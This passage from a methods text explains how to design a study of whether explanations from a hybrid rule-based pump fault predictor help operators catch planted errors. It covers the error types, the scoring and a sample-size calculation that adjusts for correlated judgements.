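- **A missing rule.** The regressor correctly forecasts 97 °C, but someone has deleted the rule about heat. The hybrid gives a fault probability of 0.15 when it should be 0.97. To catch this from the explanation, an operator has to notice that a reason is absent.
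- **A rule that is too broad.** Someone has shortened "vibrating and worn" to "worn", which raises pump 7's fault probability to 0.53 and triggers a needless inspection. Here the explanation displays the bad reason, so the error should be easier to catch.

Only the first kind of error affects all four groups. For errors in the rules, the useful comparison is between the hybrid with and without its explanation. The engineer should report the kinds of error separately, since an explanation may expose bad rules without exposing bad forecasts.

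A test has to count right recommendations that people reject as well as errors they catch, because people can catch more errors by distrusting everything. Suppose one group rejects 70 per cent of wrong recommendations and 40 per cent of right ones, while another rejects 60 per cent and 10 per cent. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the first group makes the right decision 61 per cent of the time and the second 87 per cent. The share of planted errors also matters. If half the recommendations are wrong, operators may become more suspicious than they would be at work, but if only one in 20 is wrong, the test will need many cases to include enough errors.

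### How many people it takes

Suppose operators catch 60 per cent of errors without the explanation, and the engineer wants to detect a rise to 70 per cent. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of that size, the number of judgements needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}\approx356$$

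where p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.70 and p̄ is their average, 0.65. Only judgements of planted errors count towards the 356. Detecting a rise to 65 per cent would take 1,471 per group. With 80 judgements per group, the number the clinicians' pilot had for each kind of screen, a test could reliably detect only a rise to about 80 per cent.

The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, but one operator's judgements are correlated because a careful operator is more likely than a careless one to catch each error. If each operator judges m planted errors and the correlation between one person's judgements is ρ, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With eight errors each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.4. The test then needs about 855 judgements per group, or 107 operators instead of 45.

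Cases differ in difficulty too, so the planted errors should come from many different pumps. The analysis can account for both kinds of variation with a separate effect for each person and each case, as Nyberg and colleagues did for people and questions. The engineer should also choose the main comparison in advance. Treating three comparisons as equally important, with a correspondingly stricter significance level, would raise the 356 to 475 before any adjustment for repeated judgements.

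Four groups of 107 operators add up to 428 people, more than most plants employ. The engineer could recruit from several plants or have each operator use all four screens in random order, with different cases on each. The second option needs fewer people because it compares each operator with themselves. But operators who have read the explanations may remember the rules when they later use a screen without explanations, which would make the explanations look less useful than they are.
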